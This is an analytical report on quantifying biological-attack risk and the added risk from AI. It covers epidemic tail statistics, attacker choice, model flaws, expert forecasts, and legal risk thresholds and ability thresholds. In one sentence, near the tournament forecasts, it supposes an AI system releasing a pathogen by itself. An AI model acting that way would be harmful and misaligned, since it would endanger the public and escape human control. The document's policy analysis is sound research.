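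Natural epidemics at least share the mechanism of contagion with the worst biological attacks. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. They estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.6, which implies an infinite average. Because deaths can't exceed the world's population, they rescaled the tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the tail on that scale and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data.

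Their estimate of the exponent is less certain than this account suggests. The standard error of the tail parameter was 0.52, so a rough 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.4 to 1.7, which includes both rows of the first table on tails. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found that a log-normal curve fits the same 72 epidemics just as well. He also showed that the list is patchy, with only one epidemic between 735 and 1485 (the Black Death) but about one every two years after 2000.

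Choosing the log-normal curve would not make the average much safer to use, even though the average of a log-normal distribution is always finite. With the values Corral fitted, the average is about 26 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from tolls that are impossible because they exceed the world's population. Whichever curve the analyst picks, the average depends on where they cut the curve off. For a power law with an exponent of 0.6 that starts at 10,000 deaths, the average is 3.4 million if the largest possible toll is 8 billion and about 580,000 if it is 100 million.

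The list of natural epidemics can inform the number of deaths in Righetti's model but not the chance that a release starts an epidemic, because it leaves out outbreaks that died away after a few cases. It is only a rough guide to how many people a deliberate epidemic would kill, since medicine, travel and the number of people at risk have changed since most of these epidemics. To adjust for population growth, Cirillo and Taleb calculate that a plague in the second century killed 3.7% of the world's population, which would be 283 million people today. Corral questions such scaling, since an epidemic confined to one region should perhaps be scaled by that region's population.

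An attacker's choice of agent could also raise or lower the toll. An agent chosen because it is dangerous might cause a worse epidemic than a typical natural one, but if it is a known virus, health authorities may already know how to recognise and treat it. If AI helped someone create a new virus, it would not be on any historical list.

The most useful response to a heavy tail is to fit several curves, state the cut-off, and report the chance of exceeding particular sizes as well as the average. With an exponent of 0.6, about 6% of epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people kill at least a million, whether the cut-off is 100 million or 8 billion. This percentage still depends on the exponent. Corral got an exponent of 0.34 when he fitted a power law directly to the list, which raises the 6% to 21%.

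### Attackers who choose

The probability of a biological attack is hard to estimate partly because terrorists, unlike epidemics and earthquakes, can change their plans in response to a risk assessment. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used event trees that ran from a terrorist's decision to attack to the consequences. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities, including those for which target and agent the terrorists would choose, and simulations estimated the casualties.

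DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. Five members of the review committee summarised the 2008 review in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Their main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like equipment failures, even though terrorists look for the option that best serves their aims.

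Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the use of planes, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But that figure covers only one scenario, and a complete event tree would add the risks from all the other targets and weapons. The more serious error is in how the experts spread probability across the attackers' options. Suppose a group has ten options, nine of which would kill 1,000 people and one 100,000. Experts who think each option equally likely would expect an attack to kill 10,900 people. If the group knows its options and wants to kill as many people as possible, they should expect 100,000 deaths, because it will choose the deadliest option.

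The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that DHS's models were more detailed than the data could support, which gave an illusion of precision. It also reports mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. Officials could not easily use the tool to compare safeguards, and the council's committee unanimously judged it an unsuitable basis for later assessments. DHS replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

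*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that attackers may respond to the estimate itself. It was a reply to a 2010 article by Ezell and others, who saw no fundamental difference between conditioning probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural hazards. A defender's ranking of likely attacks can defeat itself if attackers avoid the ones at the top, or fulfil itself if attackers who are unsure what will work copy them. A published ranking of AI models by how much they help attackers could similarly steer attackers to the models at the top.

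Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In an example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the obvious plan to defend against. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether each plan would work, and prefers A if both would. The expected deaths then change as follows:

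| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The experts' probabilities are correct in all three rows, but defending against B alone is best only in the first. Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. In another of their examples, 46% of type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of type B, even though both elite and ordinary attackers did better with B. Type A looked more successful only because the elite attackers had mostly used it. A defender going by the overall rates would protect against A, but if this pushed attackers towards B, the success rate within each group would roughly double.

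One remedy is to calculate the attackers' choice instead of asking experts for its probability. The committee proposed three ways to do this:

- a decision tree in which the attacker picks the best branch;
- a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender then limits the damage;
- a game-theoretic model with uncertain outcomes.

All estimates of this probability require assumptions about what attackers want and know. Many biosecurity practitioners argue that someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might choose an epidemic, while someone with a political aim would probably choose a bomb. The estimated probability of a biological attack could therefore be near zero or near one, depending on the motive the analyst assumes. Lone attackers may also be confused or badly informed, and a model that assumes perfectly rational attackers would overestimate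 them.

Brown and Cox prefer robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad across a range of possible attacker probabilities. In the table, that means defending against both plans, because the worst result is then 144,000 deaths rather than 342,000. For AI misuse, the equivalent might be moderate safeguards at every developer with a comparable model, rather than very strong ones at a single company, since attackers could use a rival's model instead. The result still depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. If the range is wide enough, the method leads to spending a little on everything.

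Analysts can also leave out the probability of an attempt and report conditional risk, the harm to expect if someone tries. Dropping the frequency of attempts from Righetti's model gives the expected deaths per attempt by an average member of each group:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 65,000 | 130,000 |
| Science graduates | 1,300 | 14,300 |
| Others | 65 | 1,300 |

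Estimates of harm per attempt don't depend on the model's weakest input, the frequency of attempts. A regulator can use them to work out how frequent attempts would have to be for a safeguard to be worthwhile. In the model, AI adds 13,000 expected deaths per attempt by a science graduate, or about $114 billion at Righetti's valuation. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and prevents a tenth of that harm pays for itself if a graduate makes an attempt at least once every 114 years. Righetti's baseline implies 0.6 such attempts a year, and a rate 30 times lower still implies one every 50 years. If his other inputs are right, the safeguard would be worthwhile at either rate.

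Even conditional risk depends on the attacker's decisions. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If that chance were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100% each day, an attacker who required at least 50% would succeed 75% of the time. One who required at least 90% would succeed 95% of the time but wait five times as long on average. An AI system that helped people judge their own chances might therefore reduce the number of attempts but make the remaining ones more likely to succeed.

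### When the calculation itself is wrong

Every probability so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when an analyst drops that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

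Flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a 1999 analysis that put the risk of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far more than the risk being estimated. Other researchers found a gap in the argument after the accelerator had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

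Biological risk models are probably less reliable than particle physics. The 2006 government assessment contained mathematical mistakes, and one of Righetti's comparisons is wrong by a factor of 40. As an illustration, suppose a model of this kind has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that the yearly probability of an epidemic is 1% if it does:

| Yearly probability if the model is sound | Yearly probability allowing for a flaw |
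|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.15% | 0.24% |
| 0.005% | 0.10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The correction hardly changes a high estimate, but it stops a low one from falling much below 0.1%. The third row is roughly what Righetti's model gives without AI if attempts are 30 times rarer than he assumes. If a developer reports a risk of one in a million, that figure therefore mostly reflects confidence in the model. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example of a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on accelerator safety.

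A flaw in an ordinary estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, as Ord and colleagues accept, but when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A harder problem is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. For the baseline, 50 years without a deliberate epidemic at least limit it to below about 6% a year. A new AI system has no such record, so the 1% in the table is a guess that the analyst should state separately.

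Allowing for a possible flaw in Righetti's model affects the estimated risk added by AI less than it affects the total risk. If attempts are 30 times rarer, the model gives a risk of about 0.005% without AI and 0.04% with it, a difference of 0.035 percentage points. Allowing for a flaw reduces this difference only to about 0.032 points, assuming the risk if the model is flawed is the same with and without AI. If the model is flawed because it overlooks some way AI helps attackers, that assumption fails and the added risk could be much larger.

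The best protection against a flawed argument is a second one that does not depend on it. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three separate reasons why black holes would be harmless, each of which would matter only if the previous ones failed. If two independent models each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if half of that 10% comes from a mistake they share, the chance rises above 5%. A second team should therefore build its own biological model before reading the first one, but Righetti's reviewers did not do this.

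Ord and colleagues also recommend asking other people to repeat the calculations and a team of critics to challenge the original analysts, and checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common events. The last check is already possible for Righetti's model, which implies about six times as many attempts as the public database lists. Intelligence agencies and police forces may have records of attempts that never became public, and counting them would show how much of the gap comes from errors in the model and how much from attempts missing from the database.

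## What expert forecasts of biological risk can and cannot supply

An analyst can ask specialists for the overall probability of a biological catastrophe instead of building a model step by step. The specialists' answers can account for routes that a model leaves out, but nobody else can check exactly how the specialists reached them. Forecasts can't make up for the missing record of attacks, though a regulator may learn from them which AI abilities and safeguards specialists expect to matter most.

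### The 2025 forecasts

The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The researchers surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The main question was how likely it is that a human-caused epidemic, whether deliberate or accidental, will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The researchers then asked it again under various assumptions, including 13 about what AI could do by early 2026.

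| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row covers a package of safeguards in which AI developers keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', according to the institute's summary.

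A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. The institute later put almost the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, this time also counting outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, those two figures correspond to five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The quartiles also imply a mean forecast of at least 0.33%.

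### Putting a price on an ability or a safeguard

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event, assuming something else is true. Conditional forecasts suit regulation because regulators decide whether an AI ability calls for stronger safeguards or whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost, and rarely decide about the total risk.

In the table, the AI safeguards and DNA screening together lower the yearly probability of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. Since each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, they prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth about $7.4 billion at the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another. If the experts overestimated every probability by a factor of ten, the measures would still be worth $740 million a year and would still remove about 90% of the risk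 that AI adds. The forecast doesn't show how much of this benefit comes from the AI safeguards and how much from the DNA screening.

But a conditional forecast does not always estimate cause and effect. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow, with a 0.2% risk of an epidemic, or fast, with a 1% risk. AI passes some test in 90% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, but the ability tested is useless to attackers. A forecaster should then put the risk at 0.92% if AI passes and 0.28% if it fails. A regulator might conclude that the ability more than triples the risk and pay to block it, though blocking it would prevent no deaths. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* openly compares whole futures in this way, with experts putting the risk of a deadly AI-related catastrophe five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That comparison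 is useful for planning, but it doesn't show how much any one ability adds to the risk.

The safeguard forecasts are less prone to this problem because the experts assumed the same AI ability with and without the safeguards. But the experts may still have imagined that a government willing to require screening would also be better prepared in other ways.

### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the study's predictions could be checked almost at once. Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio gave the test to teams of virologists for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

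This makes the 0.3% hard to interpret. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes the virology test and 0.3% overall, the probability of AI passing can't be more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The baseline therefore makes sense only for people who thought AI would probably fail. Once they learned that it had passed, they should have moved to about 1.5%, unless the news also changed their minds about what the test measures. Yet the later panel, questioned after August 2025, still gave a median of 0.3%. That panel had a different mix of people, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that experts associate more risk with a test score in advance than they do once a model has achieved it.

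The later panel also predicted the results of the laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with or without AI. The table shows the median forecasts of how many would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated novices both with and without AI. Their median forecast was only a third higher for novices with AI than for those without it, while the superforecasters' median doubled. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that regulators should prefer superforecasters to specialists.

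Participants in the two surveys underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. A regulator who takes the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% at face value may therefore be relying on an exaggerated link between test performance and help in the laboratory.

Forecasts that depend on laboratory results avoid part of this problem. When Parry and colleagues asked what would follow if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's model gives a similar result, with a fivefold rise in laboratory success among people without a biology PhD roughly doubling the probability of an epidemic. The two results are not fully independent, because Righetti used an earlier survey by the institute to estimate laboratory success.

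Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the overall risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. These respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures could be too low, given how badly forecasters misjudged the speed of progress on tests.

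### Two earlier surveys

In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, a survey of 85 arms-control and security experts about weapons of mass destruction. Seventy-nine of them estimated the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years. Their median estimate was 20% and their mean was 32.6%. Three put the probability below 4%, and four put it at 97% or more.

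No such attack followed. Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted after four years that the worst cases had not happened. Ten years without an attack almost refute the forecasts of the four people who were nearly certain of one, but they are only weak evidence against the median forecast. A quiet decade was only 1.2 times as likely under a forecast of 2% as under the median.

A 20% chance over ten years is about 2.2% a year. If "numerous" means at least 100,000 deaths, that is about seven times the 0.3% in the 2025 study. But "numerous" could also mean 100. If deaths per attack follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6, attacks that kill at least 100,000 people are 63 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100, so the 2.2% would correspond to 0.035% a year for the larger attacks, about a ninth of the 2025 figure. The wording is too vague to show which group was more worried.

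People who repeated the survey's results distorted them further. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) gives examples. Several news reports gave the mean probability of a nuclear attack, 29%, without mentioning that the median was 20%. One blog post misreported probabilities of 30% to 40% as a 30% to 40% increase in the likelihood of an attack. The paper also cites a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Carl Bialik argued that arms experts naturally tend to overstate risk because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable.

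The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used more precise questions. Its 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters, spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
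| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Number of biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They expected several attacks that kill thousands and none that kills 100,000, but gave a 3% chance of an engineered pathogen killing hundreds of millions. The later end date for that last forecast explains some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself, or may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for its parts. Only 14 specialists in biological risk took part, and only seven of them answered the final survey,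 which produced the first two rows of the table.

The superforecasters' 0.19 attacks by 2050 come to about 0.7% a year, more than twice the 0.3% in the 2025 study, even though the later question also covered accidents. Part of the disagreement is about which events to count. Some tournament participants started from confirmed attacks only, which gives a base rate of zero for the largest ones, while others wanted to include attempts and suspected cases.

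### Skill at one in a thousand

Superforecasters earn their reputation by forecasting events such as elections, whose outcomes are often uncertain. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) estimate how many forecasts it would take to expose someone who overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

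The number is so large partly because their two forecasters predict different events, so luck swamps the difference in skill. If both predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out. With a floor of ε, the better forecaster's average advantage is ε³/3 per question and the variance of the difference is about ε⁴/3. The number of questions required is then

n ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1 / ε²

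A floor of 1% requires about 81,000 questions, of which only about 810 would concern events rarer than 1%. A determined researcher could ask those 810. But a floor of 0.1%, which is closer to the scale of the biological forecasts, requires about 8,000 questions on events rarer than 0.1%.

People's errors at this scale also tend to be overestimates. Someone who should say 0.1% can be too high by many percentage points but too low by only 0.1 points. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone makes them think about it.

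One careless answer can dominate a mean. If one person in a panel of 77 says 50%, the mean rises by 0.65 percentage points, more than twice the median forecast in the institute's later survey. The median barely moves, which is a drawback if that person knows something the others do not.

Anchoring is also a problem, because people who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have already seen. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that published medians can become the starting point for later forecasts. The institute had published its 0.3% before the second panel gave the same figure, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The range of answers also narrowed after respondents saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, which could reflect better information, anchoring or both.

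### Whether policy should rely on such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no theory like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids. That leaves judgement, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden many people and companies because of a speculative risk.

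Biological risk has more evidence behind it. Analysts can count past attempts, study natural epidemics and run laboratory trials, and critics can dispute each input separately. But getting from that evidence to 0.3% still takes judgement, and the middle half of the forecasts from the institute's later panel spans a factor of 200, compared with 48 for the AI experts. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the 0.3% as a fact about the world. It is a weaker reason to doubt the forecast that safeguards would remove most of the added risk, because that forecast can be right even if the overall level is badly wrong.

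Their claim that unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range is less convincing. They reason that scoring rules can penalize a forecaster without limit for giving a probability of zero to something that happens. Strictly, though, a forecaster does best by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should say about 0.5%. That may look inflated next to a typical value, but it is the right input for calculating expected harm.

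Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy, partly because stated probabilities make forecasters accountable by letting others track who predicts well. The mistakes about virology tests and laboratory novices came to light only because people had given dates and percentages. If an official had said only that the same developments were "some way off", nobody could have shown the prediction to be wrong.

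The same goes for decisions about safeguards. At $8.75 million per death, a regulator's refusal to require safeguards that cost $1 billion a year makes sense on cost grounds only if they would prevent fewer than about 114 expected deaths a year. For epidemics that kill 100,000 people, that means the safeguards would lower the yearly probability by less than 0.11 percentage points. The regulator may be right, but critics can't challenge that judgement until someone works it out. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) goes further and treats the tournament's forecasts as the default, arguing that they are the best anyone can feasibly produce and that critics should have to justify using something else.

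That puts the burden of proof in the wrong place if the forecasts are the only argument for an expensive restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing, and are more willing to trust forecasts of AI milestones because those can be checked. Williams similarly suggests asking more short-term questions, such as how many synthetic DNA companies will screen orders voluntarily. A regulator could ask the same panel for both short-term and conditional forecasts, and give the conditional ones more weight only if the short-term ones proved accurate.

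## Turning a risk estimate into graded duties

A regulator who knows roughly how much harm an AI model adds still has to decide what to require of its developer. That means choosing how much risk to tolerate, finding the ability and release condition at which a model would exceed that level, and setting the duties that apply from that point. A risk model can link the tolerated level to a model's ability, but people have to choose the level.

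### How much risk other industries tolerate

Regulators in older industries often state the risk they tolerate as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. American aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

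Between the two British figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ALARP is stricter than a cost-benefit test. A safeguard that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm would fail that test, but ALARP may well require it. Critics call the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

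Few regulators seem to have worked out their limits from costs and benefits. Most copied them from other industries or countries, and many adopted the same limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual. Limits for large accidents vary far more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at one in a billion. An AI regulator that borrowed a limit could therefore justify very different policies depending on which industry it borrowed from.

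The limit also has to match the range of scenarios it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total risk allowed about the same. A limit for biological attacks by lone attackers should likewise be stricter than one for all biological misuse. The time period matters too, since a limit on harm within 12 months of release would leave out a weapon that takes years to develop.

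For harms that already exist, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They would measure this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It is less clear whether the baseline should include other companies' AI. If it does, every developer can argue that its model adds little to what attackers can already get from its rivals, and the total risk can keep rising.

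### Limits that tighten with scale

Where one event can kill many people, regulators often draw the limit as a line on a frequency–fatality diagram, which plots how often events happen against how many people they kill. The slope of the line determines how much extra weight catastrophes get.

Compare two kinds of AI misuse. One leads to 100 attacks a year that kill ten people each. The other has a 0.1% chance each year of leading to an attack that kills a million. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a regulator just tolerates the small attacks and limits the yearly frequency of attacks that kill D people to

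F(D) = 100 × (10 / D)^a

The exponent a controls how quickly the limit tightens as attacks get larger.

| Exponent a | Allowed frequency of attacks that kill a million | A 0.1% yearly chance is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | Exactly at the limit |
| 1.2 | Once in 10,000 years | 10 times over the limit |
| 2 | Once in 100 million years | 100,000 times over the limit |

With an exponent of 1, a regulator treats risks with equal expected harm equally. The Dutch nuclear limit has an exponent of 2. It permits an annual probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths. In the example, a regulator using this slope would accept 1,000 deaths a year from small attacks but an average of one death per century from attacks that kill a million.

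Some extra caution about catastrophes is reasonable because nobody can reverse a million deaths and estimates for such events are the least reliable. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious and harder to reverse. But counting each death in the largest attack 100,000 times is hard to defend to the families of people killed in small attacks. A regulator could choose a milder exponent, such as 1.2, which counts each of those deaths ten times, and disclose that choice.

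AI regulators can't copy the Dutch line itself, because it applies to nuclear installations, not to a technology that people use worldwide. The line would allow an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 100 billion years. Righetti's estimate of how often an epidemic kills at least that many, without any help from AI, is 150 million times higher.

### From a risk limit to an ability threshold

Koessler and colleagues advise against relying, for now, on a rule that forbids a new AI model's release if its estimated risk exceeds a set limit. They recommend defining a risk threshold, using a risk model to help identify the abilities that would push an AI model over it, and basing decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. Training compute would serve only as an early filter. Developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training, but it is only loosely related to risk.

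Their main reason is that tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. The knowledge needed for a risk estimate is also split, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about attackers. A direct rule would also reward developers for producing low estimates. Setting ability thresholds in advance doesn't remove this incentive, but it lets the argument happen before a company has a finished model it wants to sell. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate.

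A risk threshold is useful even if no release depends on it directly. Without one, a company could tolerate 100 times as much expected harm from cyber attacks as from biological ones without noticing. It could also decide, after seeing its results, that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences.

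But an ability threshold is only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it, and it can look more certain than it is. Regulators should therefore publish the risk limit and the risk model along with each threshold, so that others can see when the threshold should change in light of new evidence. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to be only one consideration, alongside expert judgement and established principles of safe design. They also suggest using risk estimates as an alarm. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

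Righetti's model of lone attackers can illustrate the derivation. If an AI system that never refuses is available to everyone, and its only effect is that one more science graduate in 100 can make the virus, it adds

20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × (0.03 / 1 million) × 0.2 × 2.5 million = 780 expected deaths a year

The release condition changes this figure. Anterola and colleagues represent it by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access (about 1.5% was the most that met the $1 billion limit in their cyber calculation). It can exceed 1 for downloadable weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. In the biological example it is simpler to give downloadable weights a factor of 1, since Righetti already assumes a system without refusals. The ability threshold, in percentage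 points, is then

threshold = limit / (780 × exposure)

Suppose the regulator tolerates 100 added deaths a year from one model. This limit and the exposure factors below are invented. The last column shows roughly how many people a laboratory trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size from a baseline of 1%.

| Release condition | Exposure | Threshold (extra graduates who succeed) | People per group |
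|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 1 | 0.13 percentage points | 100,000 |
| Public access with safeguards | 0.1 | 1.3 points | 1,500 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.01 | 13 points | 60 |

The more open the release, the less ability the regulator can tolerate, and smaller abilities are harder to detect. A trial of the size researchers have already run could detect whether a model had reached the threshold for vetted customers, but no affordable trial could do so for downloadable weights. For downloadable weights, the regulator would have to rely on cheaper indicators and leave a wide margin. Any error in the risk model also shifts the thresholds. If people attempt attacks 30 times less often than Righetti assumes, the threshold for downloadable weights rises to about 4 percentage points.

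### What triggers duties today

No current rule in the table works this way from start to finish. For the three companies, the table covers only cyber attacks and gives the date of each policy.

| Rule | What it applies to | Harm or ability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
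| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | No figure |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or designated for their capabilities | Systemic risk | Considered, but with no numerical limit |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Its own models | Ability to automate or scale up cyber attacks | None |
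| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Its own models | Added expected harm "at severe scale" | Implied, but no figure |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Its own models | No cyber threshold | None |

The American state laws select developers by compute and company size, then leave most of the risk assessment to them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report to the state on the risk from internal use, normally every three months. The legislature wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but SB 53 includes no scale for measuring those risks.

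The words "foreseeable and material" are hard to apply without a number. If AI raises novices' laboratory success by the factor of 1.42 estimated in the trial with 153 participants, Righetti's model implies about one extra epidemic every 6,500 years. Lawyers could argue either way on whether that is material.

California's definition excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook as the other source, but not to a competitor's chatbot. For cyber attacks, the definition covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

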